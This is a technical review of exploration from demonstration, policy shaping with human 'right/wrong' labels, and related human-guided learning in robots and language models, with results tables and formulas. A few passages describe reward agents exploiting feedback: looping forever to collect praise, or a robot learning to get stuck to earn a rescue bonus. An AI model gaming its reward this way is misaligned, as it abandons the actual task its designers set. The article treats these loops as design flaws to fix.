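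When 30 per cent of the demonstrator's moves were random, the agent needed only about 3 per cent more episodes than with a perfect oracle on the two smaller boards, and 18 per cent more on the largest. Subramanian and colleagues explain that there are usually several equally useful routes to a state, and that random moves may even show the agent more of the game. At 50 per cent, the number of episodes roughly doubled on the two smaller boards. The agent still needed 22 to 26 per cent fewer episodes than epsilon-greedy. Random mistakes are probably the easiest to tolerate, though, because they tend to cancel out when the agent fits a policy to the recording. A person who always makes the same mistake might do more harm.

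Subramanian and colleagues also write that EfD's advantage grows with the size of the board. The oracle results support this only in part. Epsilon-greedy needed 2.6 times as many episodes as EfD on the smallest board, 2.7 times on the middle one and 2.3 times on the largest. The number of episodes saved rose from 4,010 to 5,361 and then 5,570, but the number of demonstrations also rose, so the number of episodes saved per demonstration fell from about 800 to about 240.

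### What the experiments did not test

The results show that the full method beats random exploration in Frogger, but not how much of the benefit comes from requesting demonstrations at the right moment. Testing that would have required a second agent that received the same number of short demonstrations at randomly chosen states. If that agent had learned just as quickly, leverage and discrepancy would have been unnecessary as triggers. Chen and colleagues later made this kind of comparison with a different learner and found that timing did matter.

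The only comparison agent that used a teacher started from optimal demonstrations, which is a weak way to use them. In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning did not match the gains of their own method in simulated landing tasks. Their agent kept imitating throughout training and drew a quarter of every training batch from the demonstrations. EfD has not been compared with an agent of this kind, or with one that learns from a person's feedback on its actions.

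Both human teachers already understood how the frog and the cars moved, so the study provides little evidence about untrained users. The researchers also did not try EfD on a robot. Subramanian writes that the dissertation's methods assume a small set of separate actions, which excludes most robotics, and that people may find it hard to give demonstrations by controlling a robot's joints directly.

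### Exploring with the same statistics but no teacher

In chapter 4 of the dissertation, Subramanian replaces the person with a second learning problem. The agent keeps its ordinary Q-values for the task and learns another set for exploration, using a reward that is high wherever leverage or discrepancy is high. When it explores, it takes the action with the highest exploration value. Subramanian calls this Automatic Policy Exploration (APE).

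To turn each statistic I into a reward, the agent rescales it:

$$R = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

$I$ ranges from 0 to 1 for leverage and from 0 to 9 for discrepancy. As printed, the formula omits $I - I_{\min}$ and would give every state the same reward, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear. The agent adds the two rewards and needs no thresholds, because a slightly unfamiliar state gets a slightly higher reward. The rewards change as the agent learns, so the exploration values are not guaranteed to converge.

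APE learned Frogger faster than the other automatic methods but more slowly than EfD. Because APE and EfD rely on the same two statistics, comparing them is the dissertation's closest measure of what a teacher adds. The comparison is imperfect because APE also drops the softmax and computes discrepancy differently. On a small gridworld with puddles, APE did about as well as methods that favour rarely visited states. When balancing a pole on a cart, it started slowly but reached a better solution sooner than Texplore, a method that learns a model of the task.

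The dissertation's introduction also promises a demonstration on Atari games, and its conclusion mentions results on "a popular Atari game with image input". But Chapter 4 reports results only for the gridworld, the pole and Frogger, so the dissertation contains no evidence for the Atari claim.

### Guiding robots with human corrections

A similar idea is central to current robot learning, but there is little sign that it came from EfD. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the 2016 paper only in a general remark that demonstrations can improve reinforcement learning. Q-OIL, a November 2026 method that resembles EfD more closely, does not cite the 2016 paper.

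In most of this work, a person watches the robot practise and takes over when they think it is in trouble, whereas in EfD the agent decides when to ask for help. A common starting point is HIL-SERL, which *Res-HIL* (2026) describes as combining initial demonstrations, live corrections and off-policy learning on physical robots.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, first recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The people tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than after a single bad action, and their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained robot would have done. The researchers concluded that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore.

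Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for moves the person made. A bonus like this can backfire, because Q-learning passes value backwards. The robot could learn that getting stuck is good, since getting stuck brings a person who then earns the bonus. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of Q-values:

$$\text{task target} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$\text{optimistic target} = r + \text{bonus} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

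The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic values, but both targets use the task values to estimate the next state's value, so the bonus never spreads to earlier moves. When the researchers removed this separation, success fell as they increased the bonus.

On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. On two harder two-armed tasks, it put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts and poured coffee beans in 70 per cent, compared with 0 and 30 per cent for the best competing method. One person supervised all three single-arm tasks, so those results, like EfD's, are weak evidence of how performance varies between teachers.

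Q-OIL separates exploration from the task's reward less strictly than EfD does, because its policy also includes a small, fixed incentive to imitate the person's corrections, which remains after the bonus disappears. In *Res-HIL*, the person has even more influence, since the timing of interventions changes the reward itself.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) addresses another side effect of human rescues. When a person saves a failing attempt, training may credit the robot's earlier mistakes for the success. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a model to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back to a promising state, which cut human interventions by 57 per cent and raised average success by 8.6 per cent. Its recoveries lead to states where the robot is already predicted to do well, whereas EfD's demonstrations lead to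 states the agent models poorly.

### Guiding language models with partial solutions

A language model learning to solve hard mathematics problems can get stuck much as the frog does. The usual training method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) notes that several recent methods for language models follow a similar intuition to classical methods that used demonstrations to start exploration when rewards were rare.

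Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, give the model the opening of a human-written solution and have it finish the solution. They choose the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once, and train it on an equal mix of these guided problems and the originals. The model earns reward only for its own continuation and never trains on the human text, so the human solution affects where the model explores, much as a demonstration does in EfD.

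On competition mathematics, the trained model solved up to 58 per cent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 48 per cent before training. Imitating the human solutions worked less well because it disrupted the model's own way of reasoning.

Unlike EfD, where a demonstration shows the frog how to reach the fifth row, POPE in effect places the frog there. The model must later reach a similar position without help. To test how it learns to do this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening steps it was given. It then solved more of the guided problems but did worse on the original problems. They infer that going back over the given steps helps the model learn to reach them on its own.

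*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the opening from correct solutions that models produced in earlier runs, rather than from a person, and again uses it only to guide exploration. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the opening's length during training, based on earlier findings that a model learns most from a problem when about half of its attempts succeed.

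## How exploration from demonstration relates to policy shaping

Three years before EfD, the same group published *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian, Isbell, Thomaz and colleagues, 2013), which introduced an algorithm called Advise. Instead of giving demonstrations, a person watches the agent play and labels individual actions "right" or "wrong". Advise treats these labels as evidence about which action is best. Like EfD, it changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the task's reward.

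### Why the group stopped treating feedback as reward

Thomaz had already found that people don't give approval the way a game awards points. This contradicts an assumption behind the obvious way to use approval, which is to turn it into reward, for instance by adding a point for each "right" and subtracting one for each "wrong", and then run Q-learning unchanged.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could only send Sophie a score between −1 and +1, which they could attach to an object, and Q-learning treated every score as ordinary reward. Only one person failed to teach the task, but many used the scores for more than evaluation.

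Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so they were presumably telling her to pick it up, but the algorithm could not interpret a reward as advice about the next action. About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right. They also gave feedback more often as training went on and they saw it working, although Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a related, earlier finding by Isbell that people stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned the task. An agent that maximises praise is then no longer rewarded for good behaviour.

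Praise used as reward can also outweigh the reward for completing the task. Suppose a person says "right" whenever the frog hops forward, stays silent when it hops back, and each "right" is worth 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping back and forth forever is worth about 5,000 points, ten times the 500 for reaching the goal in the 2013 version of Frogger. Griffith and colleagues encountered such loops when they tested feedback as reward, and in Frogger they had to reduce the value of each feedback label to one point.

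### How Advise uses the labels

Advise needs one number from the designer, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label is correct. Suppose an action has received some "right" and some "wrong" labels, and Δ is the first count minus the second. If the action is good, each "right" has probability C and each "wrong" has probability 1 − C. If it is bad, the two probabilities change places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

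$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This treats each action separately, so several actions in a state can be good. Griffith and colleagues instead assume that the person has one best action in mind, which makes a "right" for one action count against the others. The feedback policy is then

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j} \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

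In the shorter form on the right, each extra "right" label multiplies the action's weight by 4 if C is 0.8, but by only about 1.2 if C is 0.55. If C is 0.5, labels have no effect.

The agent also learns from the task's reward, using *Bayesian Q-learning*. This keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws a value for every action many times and counts how often each action comes out on top, which gives a second policy, $\pi_R$. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result. Here is an example with C = 0.8:

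| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net labels (Δ) | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Weight from labels | 16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Feedback policy | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Reward-based policy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combined policy | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The agent's own experience favoured action 2, but a few labels were enough to outweigh it. Further experience could reverse this. If it raised the reward-based probability of action 2 to 0.998, with 0.001 for each of the others, the combined policy would choose action 2 about 94 per cent of the time despite the same labels.

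Multiplying is the optimal way to combine two sources of evidence if they are independent once the right answer is known. The formula also assumes that errors in different labels are independent, which is less plausible. As Cederborg and colleagues point out, a person who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, making the same mistake five times would cut a good action's weight by a factor of 1,024.

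### Results with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5×5 Pac-Man board with one ghost and a 4×4 Frogger board with two cars. A simulated teacher labelled each action with probability L, and each label was correct with probability C.

They compared Advise with three methods that first convert labels into numbers. *Reward shaping* adds those numbers to the task's reward. *Action biasing* adds them to the Q-values, but only when the agent chooses an action. *Control sharing* sometimes has the agent take the action with the best feedback, regardless of the Q-values. The table scores the first 300 episodes, where 0 means no improvement over Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher and 1 means the maximum possible reward.

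| L and C, as printed | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
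| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise far outperformed the other methods when every action received a correct label. At L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, it gained essentially nothing, though it avoided the large losses the other methods had in Pac-Man. At L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, it did worse than action biasing in Pac-Man but better in Frogger.

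The two middle conditions need caution because the published table gives the title "Reduced Consistency" to L = 0.1, C = 1.0 and "Reduced Frequency" to L = 1.0, C = 0.55. The titles look swapped, but the error may be in the settings instead. The researchers report that action biasing performed comparably to Advise in Frogger with reduced consistency, which fits 0.05 against 0.02 much better than 0.04 against 0.16. It would also make more sense for Advise to gain nothing from nearly random labels than from rare but perfect ones. The dissertation reprints the table with the same headings.

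The comparison also favours Advise somewhat. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout, but gave Advise the true value of C in each condition. They acknowledge that other settings might have helped the competing methods, but argue that C describes only the teacher, whereas the other methods' parameters also depend on the task. On a 6×6 Frogger board with four cars, Advise still helped with its one parameter unchanged, while the other methods made almost no difference.

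A wrong value of C did less damage than one might expect. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed most of the benefit, but assuming 1.0 made the agent learn faster. Setting C to 1.0 is risky in general, because the formula then treats a single label as proof. Griffith and colleagues recommend slightly overestimating C.

### Twenty-six human teachers

The simulated teacher of 2013 accepted only one action per state. Where several were equally good, the researchers deducted 10 points from the extra ones so that only one was best. Cederborg and colleagues replaced this teacher with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers played and recorded the games themselves so that every volunteer judged the same moves.

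An agent then learned each board with Q-learning and softmax exploration, using the stored labels and an assumed C of 0.7. This version used the formula that allows several good actions, which gives labels less influence. In the worked example, action 1 would get 43 per cent instead of 88. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
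| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, not told how the agent would interpret silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to do better than people, but people's labels raised the score by 36 and 59 points on the two boards, while the oracle's raised it by 18 on each. The oracle used a single winning policy and labeled as bad any move that departed from it, including moves that led to a win by another route. People approved of several ways of winning. An oracle that did the same might have matched or beaten them, so the result reflects the oracle's reliance on one policy as much as the people's skill.

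EfD probably tolerates noisy routes for a similar reason. In both cases, much of what looks like error compared with a single best policy is harmless.

The volunteers gave no label for about 30 per cent of the actions. Treating silence as approval improved the agent's scores, even when the researchers had told people that silence would count as disapproval. The recorded play was much better than random, so labelling every action in the videos "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad". Treating silence as approval would therefore have helped on these boards whatever the volunteers meant by it.

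The recordings made the comparison fair, but the teachers never saw the agent they were teaching. This prevented them from adjusting their teaching to the learner's responses, a behavior Thomaz had found in 2006.

### Would demonstrations have been better?

The NeurIPS conference, which accepted the 2013 paper, published the paper's reviews and the researchers' replies. One reviewer thought the improvement was too small for the amount of information the teacher provided. The reviewer argued that if the agent received the same information in the form of demonstrations, it could start from a very good policy and improve from there.

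The researchers replied that people may not know what to do in every situation, and can sometimes judge an action more easily than they can give a complete and optimal demonstration. They added that feedback and demonstrations could benefit each other, and that one can convert a demonstration into step-by-step feedback. Each recorded action would be labeled "right" for the state in which it was taken.

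The reviewer's suggestion seems reasonable for small boards, where a person can play well from start to finish, but EfD's experiments later supported the researchers' doubts about complete demonstrations on larger boards.

The conversion would work for recordings of good play but would be a mistake for EfD's recordings. When the agent requests a route away from the goal, the conversion would label every step of that route "right", even though the person was only answering the request and never claimed that the moves were good.

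Another reviewer asked about trainers who change their standards, such as someone teaching a rat to pull a chain who first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Earlier approval could mislead the agent later. The researchers answered that feedback in this case guides exploration, while the agent learns the value of its actions from the task's reward. Demonstrations play a very similar role in EfD.

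### Comparing the two methods

| | EfD | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A route between two states | "Right" or "wrong" for an action the agent has just taken |
| What the person must know | How to move around in the task | Which actions are good |
| Who starts the exchange | The agent | The person |
| How the method models mistakes | It has no explicit model | One probability, C, for all labels |
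| Which actions human input affects | Exploratory actions | Every action |
| What limits scale | The matrix needed for leverage, and linear features | Separate labels and value distributions for each state and action |

EfD and Advise differ in which actions human input affects, and this matters most when the person is wrong. An EfD agent uses the demonstrations less as it explores less, so a bad route eventually stops affecting its behaviour. An Advise agent uses the labels at every step. If a person keeps labelling the best action as wrong, the agent may rarely try it and so never gather the experience that would correct the mistake. However, if a teacher is known to be unreliable, a lower C makes Advise give their labels less weight, and EfD has no comparable setting.

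Both methods multiply human guidance by a policy based on Q-values, but the Bayesian argument for doing so applies only to Advise, where each factor estimates which action is best. In EfD's mixture, the demonstration policy predicts what the person would do on the way to an unfamiliar state, and leverage measures novelty. EfD's product is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't combine independent estimates of which action is best.

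In the dissertation, Subramanian groups the two methods as policy-based exploration, but writes that only policy shaping balances exploring and exploiting in a principled way. EfD's exploration rate falls on a schedule the designer chooses, regardless of how much the agent has learned. With Advise, the agent explores while its value distributions overlap and explores less as they separate. But Bayesian Q-learning tends to stop exploring too early, and Griffith and colleagues corrected this with a parameter they tuned by hand for each game.

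No published experiment seems to compare EfD and Advise directly. Their Frogger results aren't comparable because the boards and scoring differ. By the rough calculation used earlier, a frog moving at random would need about 30 moves to cross the 4×4 board used for Advise in 2013, compared with 225 on EfD's smallest board. The 4×4 board therefore hardly poses the problem of a distant reward that EfD addresses.

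Advise would also have difficulty on EfD's boards, because most states would have no labels. A label applies only to the exact state in which the person gave it, and the frog would seldom meet the same arrangement of cars twice.

### Extending feedback to new states

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, addressed this problem with Deep Policy Shaping. A neural network learns from the labels to estimate the probability y that an action is optimal, including in states where nobody has given feedback. The training allows for mistakes by predicting the label as well as the action's quality:

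$$P(\text{label is "right"}) = yC + (1-y)(1-C)$$

At C = 0.8, even when the network gives a probability of 1 that an action is good, the expected rate of "wrong" labels is still one in five. The agent multiplies the network's estimates by the action probabilities from a deep Q-network, as in Advise. The influence of feedback now fades over time, which brings the method closer to EfD.

The researchers tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm with five actions, using a trained network as the teacher. They averaged the results over 100 random parameter settings, because few people would have the patience to teach an agent repeatedly while someone tuned its parameters. With perfect feedback, the area under the learning curve was 16 per cent larger than without a teacher. When 75 per cent of the feedback was correct, the gain was about 4 per cent and not statistically significant, and at 60 per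 cent there was no gain.

A longer version, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, also reports results for the best of ten settings. In these results, Deep Policy Shaping beat DQN-TAMER, a deep version of an older feedback method, by 14 per cent when 75 per cent of the feedback was correct. When 60 per cent was correct, it did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. The agent received the true value of C each time, and the researchers left tests with people to future work.

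### Asking for feedback and combining it with demonstrations

Advise lets the person decide when to comment. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) let the agent ask for feedback, which brings policy shaping closer to EfD, in which the agent also makes requests. After each episode, their agent requests labels for the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. It also estimates a separate C for each teacher, so it can learn from one who is usually wrong by reversing that teacher's labels.

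They compared these requests with requests made at random moments. Choosing the moment made almost no difference in Taxi, where many routes work, but helped more on a Frozen Lake map with narrow passages. In a simulation of blood glucose control, a virtual adult's glucose was in the healthy range 89 per cent of the time with chosen moments, 80 per cent with random ones and 61 per cent without feedback. All the teachers were simulated, and the method still needs a table of states.

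Erskine and colleagues suspect that uncertainty is a poor guide when several actions are equally good, because the agent can't decide between them but gains little from asking. EfD's discrepancy has a similar weakness when rewards are random.

Most work that combines demonstrations with evaluations does not use them to guide exploration. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes promising results from combining corrections with evaluations, which let an expert discard bad examples before a robot imitates them. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) notes that some recent imitation methods also request help when they are uncertain.

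In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) went back to learning a reward from people's input, for tasks where the agent has no reward of its own. They trained separate reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings and demonstrations, and averaged the models' predictions. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback on one simulated walking task, but on another it did no better than the six kinds did on average.
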